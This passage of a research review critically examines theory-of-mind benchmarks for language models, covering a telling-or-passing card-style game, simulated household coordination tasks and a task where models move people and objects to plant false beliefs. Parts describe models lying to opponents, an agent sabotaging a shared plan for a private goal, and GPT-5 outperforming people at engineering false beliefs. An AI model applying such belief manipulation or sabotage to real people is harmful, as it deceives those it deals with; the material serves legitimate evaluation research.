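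However, the list also lets the model choose correctly by comparing two words, because its two lines name the same object only when B is right. The model no longer has to follow the sequence of events either, so the improvement does not show that beliefs were the only difficulty. A list of physical facts alone, such as what was in the bag when B left and what is in it now, would help separate difficulty with beliefs from difficulty following events.

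The second control kept the scene but asked the models what B believes is in the container instead of asking for a move. Excluding Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not keep to one-word answers, the same models named the object correctly 99.7% of the time. The gap between reporting a belief and acting on it looks very large. If choosing a move required only the two steps that the controls test separately, and the models did them equally well together, we would expect about 97% correct moves (0.997 × 0.974) instead of 64.3%.

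The comparison is less direct than it appears, because Ackerman scored this question only on false-belief scenarios, while the typical mistake in the game was telling a teammate whose belief was true. The models may well have named the true beliefs correctly too, since the answer is what is in the container. But they could do that without noticing that B's belief matches the facts, and this match is what makes telling B a waste.

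Ackerman also gave both controls to seven weaker models. Listing the beliefs did not consistently help six of them, and the average for true versus false belief rose only from 42.9% to 50.2%. Yet they answered a simple question about the facts almost perfectly and, when asked about B's belief, named the false belief 78.6% of the time on average. Weaker models therefore also seem to have trouble turning a stated belief into a sensible move. GPT-4o-mini scored 50% with or without the list, which fits Lombardi and Lenci's finding that stating the speaker's knowledge did not evidently help it. It was also the only model that clearly failed the question about B's belief, answering correctly only 16% of the time and otherwise naming what was really in the container.

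### More events or more changes of belief

Ackerman lengthened the scenarios in two ways to test whether the models were simply losing track of the scene, in which case any extra detail should make them worse. Some versions added events, such as moving a brick back and forth between two containers that nobody will be asked about. Others added changes in what the players knew or believed, which he calls epistemic state transitions. For example, if B leaves, comes back and leaves again, B's access to the facts changes each time, and A has to work out which objects B last saw.

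In models that could do the tasks without reasoning, certain kinds of extra changes lowered accuracy, while extra events had no consistent effect. Ackerman takes this as tentative evidence that models have something like a limited working memory for other players' mental states. Longer scenes alone did little harm, which is also evidence against the idea that the scenes were too long or complicated.

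The effect does not appear in the average over all 22 models tested without reasoning. They averaged 68.1% on the teammate's knowledge with the original scenarios, 70.2% with more events and 67.1% in a set with few changes of belief. Models already near chance may simply have had little accuracy to lose, but the result still depends on the minority that could play well.

This limit may also not be specific to mental states. Unlike the extra moves of the brick, the extra changes to what B has seen are relevant to the answer, and a model might do badly with any increase in relevant changes, including purely physical ones. We could test this by adding moves that affect the container in question while everyone stays in the room. If accuracy fell by a similar amount, the limit would not be specific to beliefs.

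### Not knowing that you might be wrong

In the own-knowledge condition, C puts an apple in the box, then A leaves while the other players stay. A must then say what is in the box. According to Ackerman, A should ask B, because someone could have moved the apple. Five of the seven models in the table scored exactly 50%, the score a player would get by passing every time if the two kinds of scenario count equally. GPT-5 without reasoning passes in Ackerman's printed example.

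Ackerman concludes that models have particular trouble representing themselves as players who, like everyone else, can miss things. He notes that children manage something similar only after the age of five. Scores in this condition were unrelated to scores in the other three, to the models' general ability and to their release dates. The result contrasts with his earlier finding that models released since early 2024 show increasingly strong evidence of some kinds of self-knowledge.

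Asking is the better move only if A thinks someone has probably changed the box's contents. Let p be the probability that the apple is still there. Passing earns p points on average, and asking a truthful teammate earns 1 − ½ = ½, so asking is better only when p is below ½. A player who is 70% sure that the apple is still there can expect 0.7 points from passing and 0.5 from asking. The rules don't specify p, so passing can be reasonable even for a model that correctly treats the contents as uncertain.

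DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, did almost exactly this in one run that Ackerman scored as wrong. Its reasoning was long and indecisive, but it accounted for the possibility that C or D had removed a brick after the model left the room. It compared the one point for being right with the half point it would keep after asking, and decided that the brick was probably still there.

The full-information control is inconclusive. Once they had the list, six of the seven models scored 100% on their own knowledge, while DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 60.0% to 43.3%. But where A had left the room, the list also included the reminder, "Things can happen while you are out of the room." The model can learn from this that its information may be out of date, and it may also infer that something did happen.

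A smaller penalty for asking would make the test much fairer. If the penalty were a tenth of a point, asking would be the better move whenever p was below 0.9, and always passing would be much harder to defend. The consistent passing is striking, and people did not do the same, but with the current penalty it is weaker evidence of a gap in self-knowledge than it appears from the 50% scores.

Related mistakes appear in other games. In the word-matching game of Rocca and colleagues, most failures to coordinate came from errors about who knew what, such as treating private knowledge as shared. In Ackerman's game, a model that passes may be treating its old information as current. A model could make either mistake if it used the facts in its prompt without considering who had access to them, and when. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* suggests that people did 11% better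 than o1-preview in its persuasion game because they knew to ask about the other player's preferences.

### What reasoning changes

Models that could reason in writing did well at tracking what other players knew, and some also reached human level at tracking what they themselves knew. In the scenario with the orange, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 paid to tell B about the orange when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning, it noticed that B was in the room when C put the orange in the bag, and it passed.

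Ackerman observes that the written reasoning typically restates what each player knows before choosing a move. The model in effect writes out the list that the full-information control provides, which would explain why written reasoning and the control both help so much. He also allows that the reasoning may help instead because a long enough text eventually includes some phrase that triggers a memorized response.

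In the own-knowledge task, models did worse when their reasoning referred to player A as "you" and better when they wrote "I", up to a point. Those that used "I" very heavily tended to repeatedly claim that they knew the answer. This doesn't show whether the pronoun itself affects performance or merely accompanies better reasoning. Asking the same model to reason in each style would be a simple test.

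Ten people are also too few to set a precise human level. Even if all ten succeeded at a task, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would succeed runs from about 69% to 100%. Their results help check that the instructions make sense, but they can't show whether a model that scores 90% does better or worse than most people.

Lying also tests whether a model uses beliefs. If opponent C must answer and has a true belief, passing gives Red a point. Blue loses half a point by lying, but the lie could prevent Red from scoring. If C is already mistaken, Blue loses the half point for nothing. A model that uses C's belief should therefore lie mainly when C is right, and reasoning models readily did. In one scenario, GPT-5-Chat passed when it had to answer immediately, but when it reasoned first, it recognized that C knew the bag held an apple and told C it held a brick. Without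 reasoning, models averaged only 18.9% on these choices in one set of scenarios. A refusal to lie is harder to interpret, since a model may have learned to be honest or may judge that an opponent wouldn't believe it.

### Are the beliefs there but unusable?

Ackerman attributes the gap between the controls and the game to a failure of models without written reasoning to form mental models they can act on. In this account, they can retrieve B's belief when asked, but they do not hold it in a form that guides their choice of move. The controls fit this explanation, but they also fit a more general one that does not involve minds.

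To choose a move at once, the model must work out what B believes and then what follows for the score, without writing down the first result. *Physics of Language Models (2026)* tested two-step inference of this kind on birth years. Models were right at least 99.1% of the time when they could give a person's birth year directly, but most did little better than guessing when they had to go through a second person to reach the year. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when other text came before the question. The models in Ackerman's game are probably far larger, so they may manage more steps. Still, a general limit on how many steps a model can take without writing them down would produce the same pattern of good answers to each part and poor moves overall.

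We could separate the two explanations by replacing B with a photograph of the bag's contents, taken before or after D swaps the objects. The model would see the photograph and could give up half a point to replace it before someone uses it to answer. If models replaced accurate photographs as often as they told teammates things those teammates already knew, the difficulty would be in combining the steps. If they handled photographs well and teammates badly, Ackerman's explanation would be much more convincing.

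*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) gives some reason to expect similar results for both. The study looked inside two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, as they answered false-belief questions. The researchers used pairs of prompts that differed in whether a character had seen a change, and copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt to the other. Attention heads pass information between different points in the text. One group of heads, in the middle layers, signalled whether the character's belief still matched the world. A largely separate group in later layers retrieved the old or the new location.

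In Qwen, much the same middle-layer heads responded when a photograph was out of date and when a copied variable in a Python program no longer matched the original. Sahin and colleagues then adjusted these heads using the difference they had measured with photographs. This shifted the model's answers about beliefs 111% as much as using the difference measured with beliefs. The difference measured with code shifted them 75% as much as the belief difference did. Sahin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a general mechanism for detecting that a record is out of date, though they do not rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs.

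That signal is almost exactly what player A needs, since A should tell B when B's belief is out of date and pass when it isn't. But Sahin and colleagues measured it at the end of prompts that contained a question about the belief, and we do not know whether a model produces it when prompted only for a move. An experimenter could look for the signal in an open model just before it chooses between telling and passing. If the signal were missing, the model would not be working out the belief until someone asked. If it were present but strengthening or weakening it did not change the move, that would be good evidence that the model represents the belief but cannot use it.

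## Household tasks with private information and few messages

In Ackerman's game, player A makes one move and the scene ends. Most cooperation takes longer, and people have to decide what to tell whom, and when, while doing their own work. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks of this kind in a simulated 3D house. Two to four agents, usually three, move objects and open or close furniture, for example to get the house ready for an inspection. Each agent has private facts, such as which cabinet a picture frame belongs on. Each can send only a limited number of messages, and room restrictions keep agents out of parts of the house.

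The study, which appeared in May 2026, found that none of the seven models succeeded in all three attempts at any task in the harder half. Yet they answered questions about one another's knowledge correctly 45.0% of the time on average. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it. The zero success rate is accurate, but it depends heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks and counted success.

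### Knowing that someone knows

Suppose agent 1 has to put a bowl on a table, agent 2 has to confirm that it is there, and agent 3 has to verify that agent 2 knows. If φ stands for "the bowl is on the table", the three requirements are

φ,  K₂(φ)  and  K₃(K₂(φ)).

K₂(φ) means that agent 2 knows φ, and K₃(K₂(φ)) means that agent 3 knows that agent 2 knows it. An agent counts as knowing a fact once it has seen it or received it in a message. Agent 1 can make φ true alone, but if agent 2 is in another room, someone also has to tell agent 2. The number of nested Ks is the task's depth, which runs from 1 to 3. In this report, K₂(φ) is first-order and K₃(K₂(φ)) is second-order. Juneja and colleagues use the same numbers in one of their tables but count one lower in their main text.

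K can't express a false belief. It treats an agent who wrongly thinks the bowl is still on the shelf the same as one who has no idea where it is, because neither knows the bowl's location. The tasks are therefore mostly about noticing that a partner is missing a fact, whereas Sally's story is about predicting what a mistaken person will do.

A standard planning program checks that some sequence of actions would achieve each goal. It handles only plain facts, so Juneja and colleagues turn "agent 2 knows the bowl is on the table" into a fact that becomes true when agent 2 sees the bowl or hears about it. In their worked example, one agent places the bowl, tells its partner that the bowl is on the table, and then uses a second message to say that it knows this itself. People would rarely need the second message, because someone who tells you where the bowl is has already shown that they know.

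A deeper goal therefore doesn't always require deeper reasoning. When the researchers checked 50 tasks by hand, 49 had a valid depth, meaning that the agent in the outermost K could not just go and look. But in 16 of those 49, a single direct message was enough to achieve the goal.

### Generating and checking the tasks

A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run commands, writes each task. It receives a house, a target depth, some existing tasks as examples, and an instruction to make the task either purely cooperative or "mixed", with private goals alongside the shared one. It first writes the goal in PDDL, a formal planning language, and then derives from it a description for all the agents and a set of secrets for each one. When it wrote the description first, it often invented requirements that PDDL could not express, such as agents feeling satisfied with the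 arrangement.

A secret may state a fact, such as "You cannot enter hallway_2", but not a plan, such as an instruction to wait for a message and then forward it. Relaxing this rule raised the average success rate from 26.7% to 43.5%, so part of the difficulty is working out what to communicate. Even so, one example secret in the coding agent's instructions states that the agent who receives it must be confident a teammate knows a certain stand is open. The agent then doesn't have to realize for itself that its teammate's knowledge matters.

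A program then checks that the objects in each draft exist and that the nesting of Ks matches the requested depth. Two models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2, score the draft from 0 to 1 on eight criteria, such as whether every agent is necessary and whether the secrets reveal the strategy. Each model's scores must average at least 0.65, with none below 0.5. Juneja and colleagues use two models because each was lenient about different faults.

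The draft also has to pass a full-information control, called calibration. A model attempts the task with every secret revealed to every agent, and the draft is discarded if the model fails. Such a failure may have nothing to do with who knows what; for example, there may be an object that no agent can reach. Without this step, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information. A plan that satisfies the planning program can evidently still fail in the simulated house. "Unsolvable" here means that the model failed, so a better model might have solved some of these tasks.

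### Two splits with different results

The benchmark has a standard split and a hard split, each with 150 tasks. The splits differ in the share of the coding agent's examples that were tasks a group of current models had failed, which was 80% for the standard split and 90% for the hard split. In the main experiment, agents had twice as many turns and messages as in the calibration run, or about 19 turns on average.

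A team succeeds if the objects and furniture end up as the goal requires. The Ks in the goal don't count towards this score, but they determine the belief questions that each agent answers after the attempt. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on each measure.

| Model | Standard: action | Standard: belief questions | Hard: action | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
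| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

On the standard split, the models show no general gap between reporting beliefs and acting on them. Both Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the belief questions, GPT-5.4 did equally well at both, and the averages are almost the same. The last three models in the table had incomplete runs, and Juneja and colleagues counted the missing attempts as failures, which may explain DeepSeek's zero. Without those three models, the averages are still close, at 27.9% for the tasks and 26.7% for the belief questions.

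About two thirds of the 40-point gap on the hard split comes from better answers to the belief questions, and the rest comes from worse actions. Compared with the standard split, belief scores rose by 26 points and action scores fell by 13.5. If the hard tasks only made it more difficult to keep track of who knows what, we would expect both scores to fall. The hard split's questions may have been easier, since they come from each task's own goal and so differ between the splits.

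### What went wrong in the failed attempts

Juneja and colleagues read the records of 40 failed attempts and classified 37 of them, or 93%, as breakdowns in coordinating knowledge.

| Type of failure | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a fact that a partner needs | 7 | An agent reveals the right cabinet only after its partner has used the wrong one |
| Acting without making sure that a partner knows | 8 | An agent opens the fridge and never mentions it |
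| Wasting scarce messages | 4 | An agent writes twice to a partner it can't reach and sends the one it can reach a less important fact |
| Sabotaging the shared plan for a private goal, or revealing that goal too early | Not given | An agent announces that it will close a fridge that the team needs open, then closes it |
| Ignoring what a partner can't do | Not given | An agent repeatedly asks a partner to put a bowl in a kitchen the partner can't enter |

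If each failure has only one label, the last two types account for the remaining 18 cases, nearly half of the total.

The clearest example of withholding involves a picture frame. Agent 1 knew the frame belonged on cabinet 43 in the kitchen, but it could not enter the kitchen. Agent 2 knew the frame was in a closet, but it could not go there. Agent 3 could enter both rooms but knew neither fact. Agent 1 should have sent the cabinet number immediately. Instead it spent the first four turns looking for the frame and a phone stand. On turn 5, agent 2 guessed and told agent 3 to use cabinet 40. Agent 3 put the frame there on turn 10, while agent 1 was busy with other jobs. Agent 1 finally sent the right number on turn 16, when agent 3 had no messages left and the attempt was nearly over.

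Agent 1 does seem to have failed to consider what its partner didn't know, but agent 2 was also at fault. It had never learned which cabinet was right, yet it gave an instruction instead of asking. That resembles the mistake in Ackerman's own-knowledge condition, where models acted as if their information were complete. A team can fail because an agent overlooks its partner's ignorance or its own, and the task score doesn't show which happened.

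Some of the other classifications are harder to accept. The fridge that nobody mentioned was open, as the physical goal required. The score ignores the Ks, so the agent's silence about the fridge could not by itself have made the attempt fail. In the same record, the team was still looking for a bottle near the end, which is a more likely cause.

The agent that closed the fridge was following its private goal of keeping that fridge closed. Juneja and colleagues say that private goals don't directly conflict with the shared one, but in this example they do. An agent that warns its teammates and then obeys one of two contradictory instructions hasn't necessarily misjudged what they believe. In the kitchen example, the researchers say that agent 2 had the relevant information in its shared context when it delegated the task, but elsewhere they describe room restrictions as private. If agent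 2 didn't know that its partner couldn't enter the kitchen, asking was reasonable the first time. The 93% is therefore best read as an upper estimate.

### Three successes out of three

The headline score requires a team to solve the same task in three separate attempts. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced this kind of measure, written pass^k, for jobs such as customer service, where an assistant that succeeds only occasionally isn't much use. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the relation that holds if attempts are independent:

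pass^k = (pass^1)^k.

On the hard split, the average success rate in a single attempt was 5.2%. Cubing that gives an expected rate of about 0.014%, or one task in 7,000, for success in all three attempts. A result of zero was therefore almost certain unless a few tasks were much easier than the rest, so it adds very little information beyond the 5.2% average.

On the standard split, some tasks were much easier than others. Gemini-Flash succeeded in 42.5% of single attempts, so if all tasks were equally hard, we would expect it to succeed in all three attempts on 7.7% of them. It did so on 22.5%. On the hard split, the published percentages correspond to 44 successes in 840 attempts across all seven models, and a model solved the same task more than once in only two cases, as we would expect if every model had a small chance of solving every hard task.

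The headline also compares a strict measure of action with a lenient measure of belief. The 45.0% is for single attempts, and the average falls to 16.4% if we require correct answers after all three attempts. The fair comparisons are therefore 5.2% with 45.0% for single attempts, or zero with 16.4% for all three. Both show a large gap on the hard split, but a smaller one than zero against 45.0%.

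The results also imply that the experiment used fewer than 150 tasks per split. Models' success rates are all multiples of 1/22 on cooperative tasks and 1/18 on mixed tasks, which gives 40 tasks in total. The reported standard errors are consistent with this. Gemini-Pro's 39.2% has an error of 4.5 points, which matches 120 attempts, whereas 450 attempts would give 2.3. With 40 tasks, a score of zero has a 95% interval from 0 to about 9%, so a model that reliably solves one hard task in twenty could still score zero by chance.

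### Choosing tasks that models fail

Failures shaped the benchmark through task selection as well as through the coding agent's examples. According to an appendix, a task could be included only if the model used for calibration succeeded with full information and failed with only the private information.

Choosing tasks this way lowers a model's score even if its ability stays the same. Suppose a model solves half of a large set of draft tasks 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, for an average of 50%. If we keep only the drafts that it fails on one attempt, most of the easier ones are removed, and the model averages 32% on the rest when it tries them again.

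More importantly, Juneja and colleagues kept tasks because a model failed to act on them, not because it answered belief questions wrongly. In the imaginary example, if the model answered half of the belief questions correctly regardless of how hard the task was, its belief score would stay at 50% while its action score fell to 32%, so the selection alone would create an 18-point gap. If the researchers had selected tasks by wrong answers to belief questions instead, they might well have found the opposite gap.

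The household tasks may also be unfair to some models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied language tests built from examples that a chosen model gets wrong. These tests lowered scores broadly, but in the smaller experiments they lowered the chosen model's scores most. The failures behind the household tasks came from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3.2, which may partly explain why the Gemini models led the standard split. But o3 was not one of those three models either, and it scored only 12.5%, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether the tasks are unfair.

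Collecting tasks that models fail is still a good way to look for weaknesses, and Juneja and colleagues want to add harder tasks as models improve. But a score on such a collection doesn't measure how often models fail at household cooperation in general.

### What full information changes

The calibration run rules out tasks that no one could physically complete. Juneja and colleagues also take it to mean that the scores reflect theory of mind, but they don't report how often each of the seven models succeeds with every secret revealed. If GPT-5.4-mini, for example, succeeded in 60% of attempts with full information, it would succeed in all three attempts on only about 22% of tasks, even without the added difficulty of private information. To know how much private information lowers a model's score, we would need its scores with and without the secrets revealed.

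Revealing every secret also changes several things at once. Agents no longer have to work out what their partners are missing, but they also don't need to search for objects, ration their messages or wait for replies. If they succeed with full information and fail without it, any of these changes could be the reason. A better control would list what each partner knows and doesn't know while keeping the facts themselves private. Agent 1 would read that neither partner knows the right cabinet, but would still have to decide to send the number.

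Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) separated some of these factors in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, using the same kind of simulated house. A simulated human and a robot shared the housework without sending messages. The researchers tested four models on 1,000 tasks with every combination of three features: seeing what the other was doing when both were in the same room, automatically pooling what they knew about objects, and being prompted to predict the other's next action.

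Letting agents see their partner reduced wasted effort in every model. Pooling their knowledge of objects cut the time taken by up to 25% but hardly changed how often the pair succeeded. Prompting agents to predict their partner lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, even though they then mentioned their partner much more often. Knowing where things are therefore has different effects from knowing what a partner is doing, and a control that reveals everything can't separate them. Szlatincsán and colleagues also warn that better coordination isn't necessarily evidence that a model attributes mental states. Poor coordination is ambiguous evidence too, since an agent may understand its partner and still plan its own work badly.

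Comparing belief questions with whole tasks has a similar problem, because a question needs only one answer and a task needs many good decisions in a row. If a task needed four independent decisions, each with the same 45% chance of being right as a belief question, the team would succeed about 4% of the time. This is close to the 5.2% on the hard split, so the low score could occur even if models had no special difficulty using beliefs. An agent may also realize something too late to act on it and still answer the question correctly. In the picture frame example, agent 1 might correctly say at the end that agent 3 hadn't known the right cabinet, even if it realized this only on turn 16.

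Scoring only the physical result creates the opposite problem, because a team could succeed without considering what anyone knows. An agent following the rule "send your secrets to everyone you can reach, most specific first" would have saved the picture frame. A message limit makes this rule riskier, but it can still work because the secrets are short and partners usually don't already know them.

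A second version of the task would reveal the rule. Agent 3 would already know about cabinet 43, and agent 1 would have seen it learn this. Sending the number would waste a message that agent 1 might need for something else. D would be the difference between the two versions in how often agent 1 sends the number early on. It would be measured on a single decision and would not depend on whether someone later drops the frame.

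### What remains of the claim

Teams of these models often failed at household tasks when facts were private and messages were limited, even though a model with all the facts had completed the same tasks. On tasks chosen for their difficulty, teams succeeded about once in twenty attempts, and in some records a needed fact arrived too late or never. These results are good evidence of a practical weakness in communication among models from early 2026 and before, all of which have newer successors. They are much weaker evidence that the models knew what their partners believed and could not use it. That claim relies on a gap that is absent from the standard split and partly results from how the hard split was constructed.

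Despite the zero, such models can sometimes adapt to what a partner knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost every time in the word-matching game of Rocca and colleagues. When only one player knew the other's job, most of the other models made the expected match in only about 20–30% of games, usually because the informed player didn't account for what the other didn't know. But that game ends after one word, and its prompt states who knows what. In the house, an agent has to work out who lacks which information while doing something else, and it has to speak up before its partner guesses.

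## Arranging events so that someone comes to hold a belief

In the experiments described so far, the model had to respond to beliefs that other characters already held. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the false-belief task. They gave the model a list of beliefs that characters should end up with, and it had to bring them about by moving people and objects, without telling anyone anything. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, more often than the human participants. It also achieved many goals after failing a set of questions about the same beliefs.

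### Predicting a belief and producing one

*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) explains why getting someone to hold a belief may demand more than predicting what they will do because of it. In the paper's example, Harold saw a food truck in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. Grace can predict that he will go north at lunchtime without thinking about his beliefs, if she has noticed that he always goes where he last saw the truck.

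Getting Harold to go south is harder. Suppose he uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot. His use of that door then reliably predicts that he is heading south, but urging him to use it wouldn't work, because he would walk out and turn north. Grace has to know what would change his belief about where the truck is, such as a look out of the south window. Ho and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning needs a causal model of the mind, while a learned regularity is often enough for prediction. They also allow that people influence each other by habit. If Grace had to redirect Harold every day, she could repeat what had worked before.

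### How a program keeps track of beliefs

Slater and colleagues built their world on the program from *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which generates stories and reliable answers to questions about them. The program keeps three records: the facts, what each character believes about them, and what each character thinks the others believe. Every action has fixed rules for updating all three.

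Take the action "Beth left the kitchen". Let W be the set of people who were in the kitchen at the time, including Beth, and let b(p) be where person p believed Beth was. After the action,

b′(p) = "not in the kitchen" if p is in W, and b(p) otherwise.

For second-order beliefs, let b(p, q) be where p thinks q believes Beth is. Then

b′(p, q) = "not in the kitchen" if p and q are both in W, and b(p, q) otherwise.

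If Anne was in the kitchen and Charles was in the garden, Anne now knows that Beth has left, and she thinks Charles still believes Beth is there.

At the end of a task, the program compares its records with the goal. No language model describes the events or judges the outcome, so the leaks and dropped events that can spoil a Concordia simulation cannot occur. The disadvantage is that the rules alone determine what characters believe. Characters never guess, forget or become suspicious, whereas a real person asked to leave the room just before someone moved her laptop might well wonder why.

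### One goal, move by move

The player, which can be a model or a person, can take six actions. It can move anyone, including itself, into or out of a room, put an object in a container or take it out, move an object to another room, and change an object's state, such as a laptop's charge.

In one goal from the instructions for human participants, Olivia should be in the cafeteria and believe that the laptop is in the break room, but the laptop should be in the reception.

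| Step | Laptop | Olivia | Where Olivia believes the laptop is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Olivia and the laptop to the break room | Break room | Break room | Break room |
| Send Olivia to the cafeteria | Break room | Cafeteria | Break room |
| Move the laptop to the reception | Reception | Cafeteria | Break room |

If the player swaps the last two steps, Olivia sees the laptop being moved and the player fails, even though she and the laptop end up in the same places either way. A player that considered only final locations could therefore get them all right and still fail.

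A second-order goal might require Liam to think that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, when she knows it is in reception. The player can show them both the laptop in the break room, send Liam away, and then take Olivia and the laptop to reception. Liam doesn't see the move, so the program doesn't change what he thinks she believes. Slater and colleagues count orders of belief as this report does.

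### The goals and the players

A first-order belief can be true or false, and a second-order belief can combine true and false in four ways, which makes six forms. Each form can concern a person's room, an object's room, an object's container or an object's state, so there are 24 base goals. Slater and colleagues used all 24, along with 64 goals that combine two base goals and 32 that combine three. They placed each goal in five settings (a hotel, a hospital, a wedding reception, a military base and a government building), which gave 600 task instances. Of these, 440 include at least one false belief and 160 include none.

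Larger goals are harder partly because one requirement can interfere with another. If Ava must know where the laptop is and Olivia must not, the player has to arrange for Ava, but not Olivia, to see it being moved.

Six models attempted every instance once. Forty people recruited online attempted 15 instances each, so each instance had one human attempt. They dragged characters and objects around a picture of the rooms, because participants in a text-only pilot had done unexpectedly badly. Before starting, the forty people had to achieve two simple false-belief goals, with up to five attempts at each.

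The table shows the percentage of goals each player achieved, calculated from the published counts and statistics. The last column shows how often the models correctly answered every question about a story that ended with the same false-belief goal achieved.

| Player | True goals | False goals | Questions for false goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 89.4 | 54.8 | No data |
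| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

GPT-5 was the only model to do better than people, and its whole advantage came from the false goals. The comparison is rough, since people used a different interface and had no stated reward for succeeding. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

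Each additional base goal cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of achieving a false goal by more than half. Nesting mattered less. The second-order parts of goals were about as hard as the first-order parts for people and the newer models, perhaps because keeping someone out of the room works for both.

### Why true goals are easier

The two Haiku models did about as well as people on true goals but achieved only one false goal between them. We would expect this from a player that does everything in front of everyone. Slater and colleagues argue that true goals still require theory of mind, because the player must make sure that characters see the right events. But the characters all start in the same room, so a player can often do this by keeping them together. The Haiku scores suggest that success on true goals is weak evidence of theory of mind, much like a child's correct answer when Sally has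 watched the marble move.

Slater and colleagues call the gap between performance on true and false goals "a positive signal for alignment efforts", since it may mean that models are better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. This is not very reassuring, because the gap seems to reflect difficulty rather than reluctance. A false goal is harder for any player because someone has to miss something, and people did 35 percentage points worse on false goals than on true ones. The gap was only 8 points (95% interval about 2 to 14) for GPT-5, the one model that was better than people at creating false beliefs. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's gap was much smaller, and that their results don't show when a model would choose to pursue a false goal.

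### Sensitivity to the setting

The five settings differ only in the names of the people, rooms and objects, so a player who understands the task in general should do equally well in all of them. Slater and colleagues report that the models' results varied more between settings than people's did. On false goals, the standard deviation across settings was about 4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2 for people.

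However, each setting has only 88 false goals. If attempts were independent and all goals equally hard, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points for GPT-5 and 5 for people. GPT-5's variation on false goals is no larger than we might expect by chance, and people may have been so consistent by luck. The evidence that the setting matters is stronger for true goals, where GPT-5's standard deviation was about 10 points and chance would give about 6. Overall, the setting seems to have a real but modest effect. Across all the models, with both actions and answers included, the odds of success were 29% higher in the hotel than in the government building and 27% lower at the wedding.

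### Acting correctly after answering wrongly

Researchers commonly assume that answering questions about a situation is easier than acting in it. If so, a model that can't say what Olivia believes is unlikely to be able to make her believe it. Slater and colleagues tested this item by item. For each goal, they generated a story that achieves it and asked the model about every part of the goal, such as where Olivia believes the laptop is, where she is and where the laptop is. The model passed only if all its answers were right. The table shows the four newer models' results on the 440 false-belief items.

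| Model | Passed both | Only by answering | Only by acting | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 |

The other three models fit the usual assumption fairly well, since they answered correctly but failed to achieve the goal far more often than the reverse. GPT-5 does not fit it, because it achieved 82% of the goals whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of the rest, so its answers were a poor guide to whether it could achieve a goal. Gemini was the best of the four at answering and the worst at acting, while GPT-5 was the best at acting and the worst at answering. GPT-5's results also differ from those on the hard household tasks of Juneja and colleagues, where models answered far better than they acted.

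Occasional slips could account for nearly all of the 74 items in which GPT-5 produced the belief but failed the questions, so these items are not good evidence that it didn't understand the beliefs. A single wrong answer fails the whole set of questions. With five questions, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time passes about 77% of sets, which is close to GPT-5's score. GPT-5 also had only one attempt at acting and one at answering for each item. If its errors in the two were unrelated, we would expect it to pass about 81 items only by acting, slightly more than the 74 observed.

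The events also differ between the two versions. When GPT-5 answers questions, it must follow a story that the program generated. When it acts, it can choose a simple route to the same result, for example by sending away everyone it doesn't need. It may lose track of a complicated story and still know what its own plan will make Olivia believe. It would be fairer to ask GPT-5 about the events it had just arranged. If it often got those questions wrong after producing the right beliefs, that would be much better evidence that it can act on beliefs it cannot report.

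The results show that a model can fail the questions about an item and still act on it successfully, so failing a quick question test may not be enough to rule out that a model could manipulate what people believe. The results don't show that a model can plan how to give a character a belief without being able to work out what that character will believe.

Slater and colleagues also gave GPT-5 larger false goals, each combining four or five base goals, and answering again became easier than acting. Their figures imply that it achieved 140 of these 240 goals (58%) by acting and passed 166 (69%) by answering.

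Newer models also sometimes act correctly despite errors in what they report, or report correctly but act wrongly. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models where a person believed an object was, so that the person could fetch it, and separately asked for a full account of everyone's beliefs. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the right place at 183 of 218 points in the histories, but its full account contained an error at 70 of those 183. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave a perfect account but chose the wrong place at 26 points. Yin and colleagues note that a choice may depend on only one of the many beliefs in the account, so a model can easily choose correctly while making a mistake about another belief.

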